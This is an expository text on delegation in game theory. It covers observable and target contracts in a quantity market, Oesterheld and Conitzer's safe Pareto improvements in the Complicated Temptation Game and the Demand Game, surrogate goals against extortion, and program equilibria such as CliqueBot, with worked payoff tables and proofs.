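Players can also reward cooperation by paying their representatives for results. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) study a game in which the players, or principals, hire agents to play for them. The contracts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. The paper shows that every Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with delegation, and illustrates this with two firms that compete on quantity.

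Subgame perfection applies to both stages. For every pair of contracts the principals might sign, the agents must play a Nash equilibrium of the game those contracts create. Neither principal can gain by offering a different contract, given how the agents would respond.

*Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* describes *target contracts*, in which an agent's pay depends on its principal's payoff but levels off at the value the principal receives when the joint payoff is highest. Beyond that point, the agent earns nothing extra by improving its principal's payoff at the other side's expense.

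We can try a simple version in the earlier quantity market, where price minus unit cost is 15 − q₁ − q₂. Without delegation, each firm sells 5 units and makes 25. When the managers get bonuses for sales, each firm makes 18. Together the firms can make at most 56.25, by selling 7.5 units in total. If they split this equally, each sells 3.75 units and makes about 28.1. Suppose the managers are each paid more as their own firm's profit rises to 28.1, and the same amount for any profit above that.

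If both firms sell 3.75 units, both managers receive the highest possible pay. Manager 1 could raise its firm's profit to about 31.6 by selling 5.625 units, but this would not increase the manager's pay. Selling 3.75 units each is therefore an equilibrium for the managers.

Owner 2 can't gain by offering its manager a different contract, at least as long as the managers don't randomise. If Manager 1 still reaches its target, Firm 1 has at least half of the 56.25 that the firms can make together, so Firm 2 has at most the other half, about 28.1. If Manager 1 can't reach its target, it maximises profit, and the best Owner 2 can do is act as a Stackelberg leader. In this market a leader sells 7.5 units while the other firm sells 3.75, which also gives the leader about 28.1.

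This simple version falls short of the full theorem, partly because the managers' game has other equilibria, including one in which both firms sell 5 units. In that equilibrium, neither manager reaches its target, and neither can raise its firm's profit by switching alone. We could rule it out by assuming that the managers play the equilibrium that gives both of them the highest payoff. Assurance preferences need the same assumption, called payoff dominance.

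The simple contract also can't support an unequal split in this market. If Firm 1's profit target were 30 and Firm 2's were 26.25, Owner 2 could pay its manager to sell 7.5 units whatever happened. Firm 1's manager would then miss the target and sell 3.75 units, and Firm 2 would make 28.1, more than the agreed 26.25.

### Shaping the agent's response

More flexible contracts can support many more outcomes. In *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, Polo and Tedeschi let an agent's pay depend on both agents' actions. They prove that every individually rational allocation, meaning one that gives each side at least what it could secure for itself, can be a subgame perfect equilibrium. They say the theorem of Fershtman and colleagues covers only Pareto-efficient outcomes, and only when money and actions enter each person's utility as separate terms.

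The proof relies on each owner acting as a Stackelberg leader towards the other's manager. The owner considers how that manager would respond to each action, then picks the combination of action and response it likes best. To support a particular outcome, Owner 1 must therefore give its manager a pattern of responses that makes this outcome the one Owner 2 likes best.

In the quantity market, this works if Manager 1 always sells as much as Firm 2. Firm 2's profit is then q₂(15 − 2q₂), which is highest at 3.75. To produce this behaviour, Owner 1 can pay its manager according to profit, minus 15 for each unit sold and minus three times the rival's profit:

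q₁(15 − q₁ − q₂) − 15q₁ − 3q₂(15 − q₁ − q₂).

Setting the derivative with respect to q₁ to zero gives q₁ = q₂, so if Firm 2 expands, Firm 1 expands by the same amount. This matching comes from the contract's apparent hostility. Manager 1 loses money whenever Firm 2 makes a profit, and each extra unit that Firm 1 sells reduces that profit by more when Firm 2 is selling a lot.

If both managers have this contract, any pair of equal quantities is an equilibrium, including 7.5 each, where neither firm makes a profit. Polo and Tedeschi consider multiple equilibria endemic to these models. Fershtman and Judd's earlier model predicted a single result only because it strongly restricted the contracts owners could write. Cooperation is therefore possible under target contracts, but there is much less reason to predict it.

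### What target contracts depend on

All of this requires visible contracts. If Firm 1 plans to sell 3.75 units and can't detect a change in Firm 2's contract, Owner 2 can secretly pay its manager to sell 5.625. Firm 2's profit then rises from 28.1 to 31.6, and Firm 1's falls to 21.1. Owner 1 has the same incentive, so with hidden contracts each firm's profit returns to 25. Visibility is plausible in some cases. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* mentions chief executives' contracts that shareholders have to approve.

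Even a small cost of making side payments can protect the original contracts from renegotiation. Polo and Tedeschi prove that every equilibrium survives renegotiation if side payments lose some of their value in transfer and larger payments lose more. For example, suppose 1% of any side payment is wasted, and Manager 2 owes Owner 2 a penalty of 400 for selling anything other than 3.75 while Firm 1 sells 3.75. To persuade the manager to sell 5.625, Owner 2 would have to collect the 400 and pay it back. This would waste 4, which is more than the extra profit of about 3.5.

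A target contract also gives the agent little guidance once it has reached the target. If Firm 2 sells 3.75 units, Manager 1 receives the same pay for any quantity from 3.75 to 7.5. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* argues that the result would therefore not hold under moral hazard, where agents have interests of their own and principals can't fully control their behaviour. A manager who slightly disliked extra production would still choose about 3.75, but one who enjoyed running a large firm would choose 7.5, which would cut Firm 2's profit to about 14.1.

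The same paper proposes contracts that give each manager a single best response and use renegotiation to sustain cooperation. Each contract pays the manager as much as it could earn elsewhere only if the firms maximise their joint profit. If one owner writes a more aggressive contract, the rival's manager expects to earn too little and threatens to leave, which reopens both firms' contracts. The owners then end up with the contracts they would have written without cooperating. In the quantity market, each owner would then earn 18, so an owner that tried to earn more than 28.1 would lose about 10.

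## The Complicated Temptation Game and improvements that hold whatever the default

So far, the players have mostly needed to know the default outcome to improve on it. Oesterheld and Conitzer's Complicated Temptation Game, like Chicken, has an unpredictable default, but Player 1 can still adopt a utility function that makes both players better off, whichever outcome would have occurred by default.

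### Two robots and two projects

As in the simple game, Player 2's robot manages a resource and can control access (C) or leave it free (F). Player 1's robot can give in to the temptation to steal (T) or refrain (R). Each robot now also chooses between two projects. Player 1 prefers Project 1 and Player 2 prefers Project 2, but the robots are more effective if they work on the same project. Each robot makes both choices at once, so each player has four actions, such as T1 (steal and work on Project 1).

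| | C1 | C2 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **T2** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **R1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **R2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 3, 5 |

(These payoffs come from Oesterheld and Conitzer's draft of December 2021, with the project numbers swapped so that Player 1 prefers Project 1, as in their story.)

If Player 2 controls access, Player 1 gets at least 1 from stealing and nothing from refraining. If access is free, Player 1 gets 6 from stealing and at most 5 from refraining. T1 and T2 therefore both strictly dominate R1 and R2. Once we delete R1 and R2, Player 2 gets at least 1 from controlling access and 0 from leaving it free, so we can delete F1 and F2 as well. This leaves a smaller game:

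| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| **T1** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **T2** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Eliminating dominated strategies can't reduce this table any further. It is an equilibrium for both robots to work on Project 1, and another for both to work on Project 2. In a third equilibrium, each robot works on its own player's favourite project with probability 3/4. The robots then work on different projects 5/8 of the time, and each player averages 1.75.

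The players can therefore predict that Robot 1 will steal and Robot 2 will control access, but they can't predict the choice of projects. Any of the four outcomes in the smaller table could be the default.

### Why refraining isn't enough

Suppose Player 1 forbids its representative to steal but leaves its utility function alone. Player 2 would then get 0 from controlling access and at least 2 from leaving it free, so it leaves access free, and the players face this contest over projects:

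| | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **R2** | 3, 2 | 3, 5 |

Both payoffs in each cell are higher than in the same cell of the previous table. If the representatives were certain to choose the same projects in both games, refraining would be enough. But they might choose differently in the new game. Suppose the default would have been (T2, C2), giving Player 2 a payoff of 4. Player 2 gets only 3 if the representatives now settle on Project 1, and only 2 if they fail to coordinate. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of a Player 2 who worries that Project 1 has become more likely.

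The commitment to refrain changes Player 1's incentives in the contest. In the default contest, Player 1 gains 3 by joining Robot 2 on Project 1 (4 against 1) and 1 by joining it on Project 2 (2 against 1). So Player 1's representative chooses Project 1 if it thinks the probability that Robot 2 will do so is above 1/4. After the commitment, the gains are 2 and 1, and the threshold rises to 1/3. A representative that puts the probability at 30% would choose Project 1 in the default contest and Project 2 in the new one.

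With these payoffs, the change should worry Player 1 at least as much as Player 2, because it makes Player 1's representative less inclined to choose Project 1. If the default would have been (T1, C1) and the representatives now settle on Project 2, Player 1's payoff drops from 4 to 3. To rule out such losses, the players would need to know how their representatives choose between equilibria.

### Copying the original contest

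Player 1 can avoid the problem by forbidding theft and also giving its representative a new utility function for the outcomes that remain. The adopted values are 4 for (R1, F1), 1 for (R1, F2), 1 for (R2, F1) and 2 for (R2, F2). Player 2 changes nothing. The game now looks like this to the two representatives:

| | C1 | C2 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **R2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 5 |

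F1 and F2 still strictly dominate C1 and C2 for Player 2. In the four remaining outcomes, Player 1's adopted payoffs equal its true payoffs in the default contest. Player 2's payoffs are 3, 2, 2 and 5, each 1 higher than in the default contest (2, 1, 1 and 4), so its preferences between actions don't change. The representatives therefore face the default contest with different labels and this constant added to Player 2's payoffs.

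If they play it the same way, each default outcome has a definite replacement. By the true utility functions, both players prefer the replacement in every case:

| Default outcome | True payoffs | Replacement | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (T1, C1) | 4, 2 | (R1, F1) | 5, 3 |
| (T1, C2) | 1, 1 | (R1, F2) | 2, 2 |
| (T2, C1) | 1, 1 | (R2, F1) | 3, 2 |
| (T2, C2) | 2, 4 | (R2, F2) | 3, 5 |

Player 2 always gains 1. Player 1 gains 1, or 2 if each robot works on the project that the other player prefers. Both players therefore gain however likely each row is. For example, if the representatives would have played the random equilibrium, the players' average payoffs rise from 1.75 each to about 2.81 for Player 1 and 2.75 for Player 2.

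The adopted function is 1 lower than the true one in three of the four outcomes and 2 lower at (R2, F1). Subtracting 1 from every outcome would change nothing, so only the extra point at (R2, F1) matters. Player 1 could get the same result by keeping its true values of 5, 2 and 3 for the other three outcomes and lowering its value for (R2, F1) from 3 to 2. Its representative would then gain 3 by matching on Project 1, and its threshold would return to 1/4.

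Player 1 doesn't have to forbid theft explicitly either. If its adopted function also subtracts more than 5 points from every outcome in which its robot steals, R1 strictly dominates both T1 and T2, and the whole arrangement is then a utility-function commitment.

Player 1 gives up something for this guarantee. A representative that thinks Robot 2 will choose Project 1 with probability 30% now chooses R1, although R2 would give Player 1 a higher average true payoff (3 rather than 2.9). Player 1 accepts these small distortions because they leave the contest over projects unchanged.

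### What "safe" means

Oesterheld and Conitzer call this kind of change a *safe Pareto improvement*, or SPI. To define it, let Γ be the original game and Γˢ a *subset game*, which keeps some or all of the original actions and may assign new utilities to the outcomes. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome that the representatives would reach in Γ. Because the players may not know this outcome, Oesterheld and Conitzer treat it as a random variable. Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

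uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) with certainty, for every player i.

It is a strict SPI if at least one player also has some chance of getting strictly more. Both sides of the inequality use the true utility function uᵢ, even if the representatives maximise something else in Γˢ.

The words "with certainty" make this definition demanding. It compares what a particular pair of representatives would do in Γˢ with what the same pair would do in Γ, and no player may be worse off in Γˢ in any possible case. If the players could calculate their average default payoffs, they could agree on a mixture of outcomes with higher averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the players can't or won't calculate their default averages, partly because the players hired representatives to avoid analysing the game. They relate this assumption to the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities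 are known, and uncertainty, where they aren't.

Their 2021 draft gives another way to think about the definition. A player might have several models of how the representatives work and no idea how likely each model is. The player can still prefer Γˢ to Γ if it does at least as well in Γˢ under every model and better under at least one.

An SPI is *unilateral* if only one player changes its action set or utility function, as in the Complicated Temptation Game. Player 2 needs no special ability to commit. It can tell its representative to play normally, or it can do without a representative and choose its own action after seeing Player 1's instructions. (In other games, an SPI requires both players to change their instructions.)

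The later paper *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) defines SPIs more broadly, as transformations of the players' strategies that necessarily make everyone better off. This definition covers players who do have probabilistic beliefs about one another.

### Outcome correspondence

To show that a change is an SPI, we need to compare play in two different games without knowing how the representatives will play either one. Oesterheld and Conitzer do this with *outcome correspondence*. Let Φ be a rule that assigns to each outcome of a game Γ a set of outcomes of another game Γ′. They write

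Γ ∼Φ Γ′ if Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

Under this rule, if the representatives would reach outcome a when playing Γ, they would reach one of the outcomes in Φ(a) when playing Γ′. If Φ(a) contains a single outcome, the prediction is exact. If Φ(a) is empty, the representatives never reach a in Γ. If Φ(a) contains every outcome of Γ′, the rule is always correct but uninformative.

We can reverse a correspondence or join several of them. If Γ corresponds to Γ′ by one rule and Γ′ corresponds to a third game by another, then Γ corresponds to the third game by applying the two rules in turn, so we can compare two complicated games in small steps.

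A correspondence Φ from Γ to a subset game Γˢ is *Pareto-improving* if, for every outcome a of Γ, every outcome in Φ(a) gives every player at least as much as a does. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if and only if there is a Pareto-improving correspondence from Γ to Γˢ.

To prove this, suppose first that such a correspondence Φ exists. If the representatives would reach outcome a in Γ, they reach some outcome in Φ(a) in Γˢ, where no player is worse off than at a. So Γˢ is an SPI. Conversely, suppose Γˢ is an SPI, and let Φ(a) be the set of all outcomes of Γˢ that give every player at least as much as a does. Φ is Pareto-improving by construction. It is also a correspondence, because the representatives' outcome in Γˢ is always at least as good for everyone as their outcome a in Γ, and so belongs to Φ(a).

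The second half of the proof shows that anyone who claims to have found an SPI is also making a claim about how the representatives' behaviour in one game relates to their behaviour in the other. We can't use the theorem to check that claim, because its truth depends on the representatives. This half of the proof also doesn't help anyone find an SPI, since it builds the correspondence from the fact that Γˢ is one.

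The proof does not rely on the two outcomes coming from games, so the theorem also applies if the representatives receive other kinds of instructions. However, Oesterheld and Conitzer think useful correspondences would be hard to establish in those cases. In a later paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider a principal who chooses which of several games a group of agents will play. The principal may want to favour one of the agents, the group's shared preferences or the principal's own preferences, and again has to compare games that may have many equilibria.

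### Two assumptions about the representatives

Oesterheld and Conitzer's first assumption is that representatives never play strictly dominated actions, and that removing such an action doesn't change how they play the rest of the game. The second part rules out a representative that avoids dominated actions but is still influenced by them, for example by favouring an action because it dominates many others.

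Their second assumption concerns *isomorphic* games, which are the same apart from the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs. Formally, a relabelling Φ of the actions is an isomorphism between Γ and Γ′ if there are numbers λᵢ > 0 and cᵢ such that

uᵢ(a) = λᵢ · u′ᵢ(Φ(a)) + cᵢ for every player i and every outcome a.

The assumption is that if two isomorphic games contain no strictly dominated actions, the representatives play them in corresponding ways.

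These assumptions imply that Player 1's change is an SPI in the Complicated Temptation Game. Under the assumption about dominated actions, the original game corresponds to a smaller game in which Player 1 chooses between T1 and T2 and Player 2 chooses between C1 and C2. The game after the commitment likewise corresponds to one in which Player 1 chooses between R1 and R2 and Player 2 chooses between F1 and F2. These two smaller games are isomorphic, with λ = 1 for both players, c = 0 for Player 1 and c = −1 for Player 2. The assumption about isomorphic games then implies that (T1, C1) corresponds to (R1, F1), and likewise for the other three outcomes. Combining these steps gives a Pareto-improving correspondence from the original game to the new one, so the theorem applies.

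The simple Temptation Game needs only the assumption about dominated actions, because dominance alone determines how the representatives play before and after the commitment.

Oesterheld and Conitzer had to word the assumption about isomorphic games carefully, because some games are isomorphic to themselves in several ways. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, renaming Rock as Paper, Paper as Scissors and Scissors as Rock gives the same game again. If representatives had to respect every isomorphism, any that would play Rock would also have to play Paper in the very same game. The assumption therefore requires them to respect only one isomorphism between any two games. It doesn't specify which, but this causes no difficulty for SPIs, because Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if one isomorphism between two games is Pareto-improving, all of them are. (In the Complicated Temptation Game there is only one.)

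They also show that representatives could satisfy both assumptions at once. Suppose each representative has a book with one game per page and a recommended action for each game. None of these games has a strictly dominated action, and every game without such actions is isomorphic to exactly one of them. To play a game, a representative deletes strictly dominated actions until none remain, finds the page with an isomorphic game and translates the recommended action back into the original labels. The order of deletion doesn't affect the result, so removing a dominated action from the original game doesn't change which page the representative uses. Isomorphic games also share a page, so the representative plays them in corresponding ways.

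The two representatives' books contain the same games but may give different advice. Robot 1's book might recommend Project 1 while Robot 2's recommends Project 2. The robots would then fail to coordinate with or without Player 1's commitment, but each player would get 2 with the commitment and 1 without it. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the representatives reaching a Nash equilibrium.

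### Where the assumptions can fail

It might seem harmless to let representatives ignore *weakly* dominated actions as well. An action is weakly dominated if another action is never worse and is sometimes better. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this would lead to contradictions, because the order of deletion can then affect the result. Take this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
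| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If we delete Top first, Right weakly dominates Left for Player 2, so we conclude that Player 2 plays Right. If we delete Bottom first, Left weakly dominates Right, so we conclude that Player 2 plays Left. The representatives can't satisfy both conclusions.

The two assumptions can also be too weak to establish an SPI that seems obvious. Suppose Player 1 had a fifth action that gave both players the same payoffs as T1 whenever Player 2 controlled access, and slightly different payoffs otherwise. After we delete the dominated actions, the default contest would have three rows and the contest after the commitment would have two, so the games would no longer be isomorphic. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a similar example in another game and suggest a further assumption, under which representatives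 treat such duplicates as a single action. Two default outcomes could then correspond to the same replacement.

Contests that are only nearly isomorphic are harder to deal with. Player 1 can choose its own representative's payoffs but not Player 2's, which, as Oesterheld and Conitzer say, just happen to match those in the default contest up to a constant. If (R2, F2) gave Player 2 a payoff of 6 instead of 5, Player 2 would gain 4 by matching on Project 2, compared with 3 in the default contest, and no function that Player 1 adopted could make the contests isomorphic. Every replacement would still be better for both players than the outcome it replaced, but the assumptions would no longer imply that the representatives reach the right replacement. Representatives may well play similar games in similar ways, but a small change in payoffs can change the choice of one that is close to indifferent.

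People may also play two isomorphic games differently if the labels or context differ, because they often coordinate on focal points. This is Schelling's term for options that stand out for reasons other than their payoffs, such as their names or history. In the Complicated Temptation Game the project numbers stay the same, so a habit of favouring Project 2 might well carry over. But the commitment could create a new focal point, because both representatives might see Project 1 as a fair reward for Player 1 visibly giving up stealing. If they would otherwise have settled on Project 2, Player 2's payoff drops from 4 to 3.

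Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of the game should include any context that affects play. The assumption would then either not apply or require the players to translate the context along with the actions. This reply keeps the assumption consistent but narrows it considerably, because a game that a player has deliberately modified always has a different history from the original. The assumption seems safest for representatives that look only at payoffs and is much more doubtful for human negotiators who care about who conceded what.

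### Why not take the best Stackelberg commitment?

If only Player 1 can commit, it can bind itself to R1. Player 2's best response is then F1, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 5. With the copied contest, Player 1 gets 5 only if both robots choose Project 1, and otherwise gets 2 or 3. A selfish Player 1 that can count on Player 2 to choose its best response should therefore choose R1, and doesn't need to predict the default.

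Committing to R1 isn't an SPI, however, because it leaves Player 2 with 3, less than the 4 it would have got if the default had been (T2, C2). Committing to R2 leads to (R2, F2), where Player 1 gets 3, less than the 4 it would have got if the default had been (T1, C1). Committing to T1 or T2 has the same problem, because it leads to payoffs of (4, 2) or (2, 4), and the player who gets 2 might have got 4 under the default. So Player 1 can't guarantee an improvement by committing to a single action, as it could in the simple Temptation Game.

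Players who care only about averages have another option in this game. Player 1 could bind itself to toss a coin between R1 and R2 and let Player 2 see the result before choosing. Player 2 would match Player 1's project, so each player would average 4, the most either could get from any default outcome. This isn't an SPI, since an unlucky toss can leave a player with 3 when the default would have given it 4. The coin toss also relies on refraining being very profitable. If (R1, F1) paid 4.5 and 2.5 and (R2, F2) paid 2.5 and 4.5, each player would average only 3.5, and a player who would have got its favourite project by default would be worse off.

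Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the Stackelberg approach is right in many cases, but reply that an unfair commitment may provoke retaliation. Even if Player 2 lacks the fine control over a representative that an SPI requires, it may be able to commit to punishing any "commitment trickery" that clearly leaves it worse off. It may have made that commitment before the game began, perhaps through an instinct for fairness.

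Reputation can have the same effect. A Player 2 that expects to meet other players later may want to be known for resisting coercion, even if resisting leaves it worse off today. But it benefits from being known to accept SPIs, because these always leave it at least as well off as the default. A player can therefore consistently punish selfish commitments while accepting safe ones.

Their main evidence is that people often split the money equally in the Ultimatum Game, as if the proposer had no advantage from moving first. The equal split is the symmetric equilibrium of a version in which both players move simultaneously.

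A high enough risk of retaliation would make Player 1 prefer the SPI to R1. Suppose Player 2 responds to R1 by controlling access with probability z, which leaves both players with 0, and never retaliates against the SPI. Player 1 then gets an average of 5(1 − z) from R1. If it thinks the robots will coordinate and both projects are equally likely, it expects an average of 4 from the SPI, so it prefers the SPI when z is above 1/5. If it is sure the robots will settle on Project 2, it expects 3 from the SPI, and the threshold rises to 2/5.

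Retaliation is less plausible here than in the Ultimatum Game. R1 leaves Player 2 with 3, and only one of the four default outcomes would have given it more. If Player 2 punishes only commitments that clearly leave it worse off, it might not punish this one, because it doesn't know what the default would have been. It has more reason to retaliate if it was confident of getting Project 2, or if it objects to Player 1 taking the larger share.

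As in Chicken, two selfish commitments can conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can verify what the other has done. In the Complicated Temptation Game, Player 1 might bind itself to R1 while Player 2 binds itself to F2, which would leave each with a payoff of 2.

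### Surrogate goals

A player facing a threat may be just as unsure what its representative will do. The representative might give in, or it might refuse and provoke the threatener into carrying out the threat. *Surrogate goals* are meant to make carrying out the threat harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea. Oesterheld later developed the more general and formal theory of SPIs.

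Baumann proposes that a player adopt an extra goal that it didn't previously care about, so that threats target this goal instead of what it really values. Suppose a company owns a warehouse worth 10 to it. An extortionist can commit to burning the warehouse down unless the company pays 4, and burning it would cost the extortionist 1. Nobody knows whether the company's representative would pay.

The company also owns a worthless shed. The company binds its representative to treat losing the shed as a loss of 10, and makes sure the extortionist knows this. A threat against the shed now gives the representative the same choice as a threat against the warehouse: pay 4 or risk losing 10. If the representative responds to both threats in the same way, the company still loses 4 whenever the representative pays, but whenever the representative refuses, the company loses a worthless shed instead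 of a warehouse. If the extortionist still threatens the warehouse, the company is no worse off than before.

The company benefits only if the extortionist switches to threatening the shed. If the two buildings are equally expensive to burn, the extortionist has no reason to prefer either. The company can encourage the switch by choosing a shed that is slightly cheaper to burn. But if the shed is much cheaper to burn, it may attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made.

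Let y be the probability that the representative pays. A threat against the warehouse gives the extortionist an average of 4y − (1 − y), which is positive if y is above 20%. If the shed costs only 0.5 to burn, a threat against it gives 4y − 0.5(1 − y), which is positive if y is above about 11%. So if y is 15%, the extortionist would not have threatened the warehouse but will threaten the shed. The company then pays an average of 0.6, when without the surrogate goal it would have lost nothing. If the shed costs 0.95 to burn, this happens only if y is between about 19% and 20%.

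The problem resembles Player 1's in the Complicated Temptation Game. The company can decide how much its representative cares about the shed, but it can't choose the extortionist's payoffs, so it has to find a surrogate target that gives the extortionist almost the same payoffs as the original. This may be impossible if the extortionist cares about the damage itself. For instance, a competitor that would profit from the loss of the warehouse has little reason to threaten a shed instead.

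The surrogate goal can also distort the representative's other decisions. A representative that values the shed at 10 might spend the company's money guarding it, or save it from an accidental fire while the warehouse burns. The company could limit the goal to damage done to carry out a threat. The representative must then be able to tell such damage from an accident, and the extortionist must understand that the narrower goal still covers its threat.

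The company also has to keep its commitment when it is tempted to abandon it. Once the extortionist has switched to threatening the shed, the company would do better to refuse every demand, since it doesn't really care if the shed burns. If it can secretly tell its representative to refuse, it saves 4 each time the representative would have paid. An extortionist who expects this will go back to threatening the warehouse.

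## Joint commitments and program equilibrium

In the Complicated Temptation Game, Player 1 can make both players better off by changing only its own instructions. In many other games, a player that did this alone would be easy to exploit, so both players have to change their instructions together, and each needs some assurance that the other will. Oesterheld and Conitzer use a game of this kind to introduce safe Pareto improvements.

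### The Demand Game

Geologists have found oil in a desert between two countries, and both want to annex it. Each country can demand the desert (D) or refrain (R), and can do either with a military (M) or with only its leader (L). A country that plays RM gives up the desert but defends the territory it already has.

| | RM | DM | RL | DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RM** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
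| **DM** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, which gives the invader 5 and the victim −5. DM and RM therefore strictly dominate DL and RL, so both countries arm. The four remaining cells, in the upper left corner, resemble Chicken. One country may get the desert (2 against 0), both may hold back (1 each), or both may demand it and fight a war (−3 each). In the mixed equilibrium, each country demands the desert with probability 1/4, so war breaks out with probability 1/16 and each country averages 0.75. But each country has appointed a commission to choose on its behalf, and nobody knows how the commissions would play.

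The countries can improve on this by giving their commissions two new instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and each must treat a clash between the two leaders, (DL, DL), as if it were worth −3, the value of a war. The commissions then play this game:

| | RL | DL |
|---|---|---|
| **RL** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DL** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

These are the same numbers as in the armed contest, so under the two assumptions behind safe Pareto improvements, the commissions demand the desert in exactly the cases where they would have demanded it with an army. Three of the four outcomes have the same true payoffs as before. In the fourth, the two leaders make rival demands instead of going to war, and each country's true payoff is 1. If the commissions would have played the random equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

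If the countries disarmed but kept their true utility functions, DL would strictly dominate RL, since it yields 1 instead of 0 against DL and 2 instead of 1 against RL. Both commissions would demand the desert, and each country would get 1. A country that would have won the desert by default would drop from 2 to 1. The pretended loss from a clash gives each commission the same reason to back down that a real war would have given it.

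Now suppose that Country 2 binds its commission to the new instructions whatever Country 1 does. Country 1 can arm and get 5, when it would get at most 2 by disarming as well. Country 2 gets −5, which is worse than a war. If the commissions would otherwise play the random equilibrium, the countries' choice of instructions looks like this:

| | New instructions | Old instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **New instructions** | 1, 1 | −5, 5 |
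| **Old instructions** | 5, −5 | 0.75, 0.75 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Inspectors who could enforce disarmament would not completely solve it, because Country 1 could still cheat on the utility function by letting its commission keep the true payoffs. That commission would always demand the desert. Country 2's commission would back down because it would still treat a clash as a war, and Country 1 would get 2 every time. Each country therefore has to make both parts of its new instructions depend on the other country's instructions.

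### Programs that read one another

Game theorists have studied this kind of conditional commitment by imagining that players write computer programs. In a *program game*, each player submits a program, which receives the other players' programs as input and then chooses an action in the original game. With two players who submit p₁ and p₂, Player 1's program chooses p₁(p₂), Player 2's chooses p₂(p₁), and player i gets

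Uᵢ(p₁, p₂) = uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)).

A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program. The usual definition covers only programs that eventually stop and choose an action when they face one another.

The standard example is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls it CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects, so the player who deviated gets at most 1.

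CliqueBot compares the two texts but never runs the other program. If each program instead ran the other to find out what it would do, the first would start the second, which would start the first again, and neither would ever choose an action.

DiGiovanni and colleagues cite a 1984 paper by Preston McAfee for a program of this type. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit J. V. Howard with introducing the concept in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz with formalising it further in 2004.

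Programs make cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they don't rule out defection. If both players submit a program that always defects, neither gains by switching to another program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that any Nash equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises is also an equilibrium when players submit programs, because each player can submit a program that ignores its input and plays the equilibrium action.

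### Which payoffs programs can support

Tennenholtz's main result is a *folk theorem*, a name that game theorists use for results showing that a very wide range of payoffs can arise in equilibrium. It relies on each player's *threat point*, the minmax payoff to which the others can hold it:

vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over player i's strategies of uᵢ).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1, because a player that faces a defector can still get 1 by defecting.

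As Cooper and colleagues state the theorem, a combination of average payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by choosing actions independently, possibly at random, and it gives every player at least its threat point. The players support such a combination by all submitting the same program. Each copy plays its part if all the texts match, and otherwise helps hold whoever submitted a different text to that player's threat point. A player that deviates therefore gets at most vᵢ, which is no more than it would have got by submitting the same program as the others.

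Many of these equilibria are unfair. For example, if the shared program has Player 1 always cooperate and Player 2 cooperate half the time, Player 1 averages 1.5 and Player 2 averages 4. Player 1 still has no reason to submit a different program, because doing so would leave it with only 1. A program can therefore enforce an agreement, but the players still have to settle on which one.

Conditional commitments can also be made without software. In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet published a folk theorem for commitment devices in general. Duclaux and colleagues give company bylaws and government constitutions as examples, and DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries could write climate bills whose terms depend on those of other countries' bills. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes ordinary legal contracts as conditional commitments, since each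 party's commitment depends on the other's.

That paper also mentions clauses in which sellers promise to match a competitor's price. In the earlier price market, if both firms promise to charge the lower of their two list prices, they always charge the same price. Undercutting takes no customers from a rival, because the rival's price falls automatically. The most profitable common price is 16.5, so a firm can do no better than to list 16.5, whatever its rival lists. Each firm then makes about 272, compared with 242 without the clauses.

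### When the texts don't match

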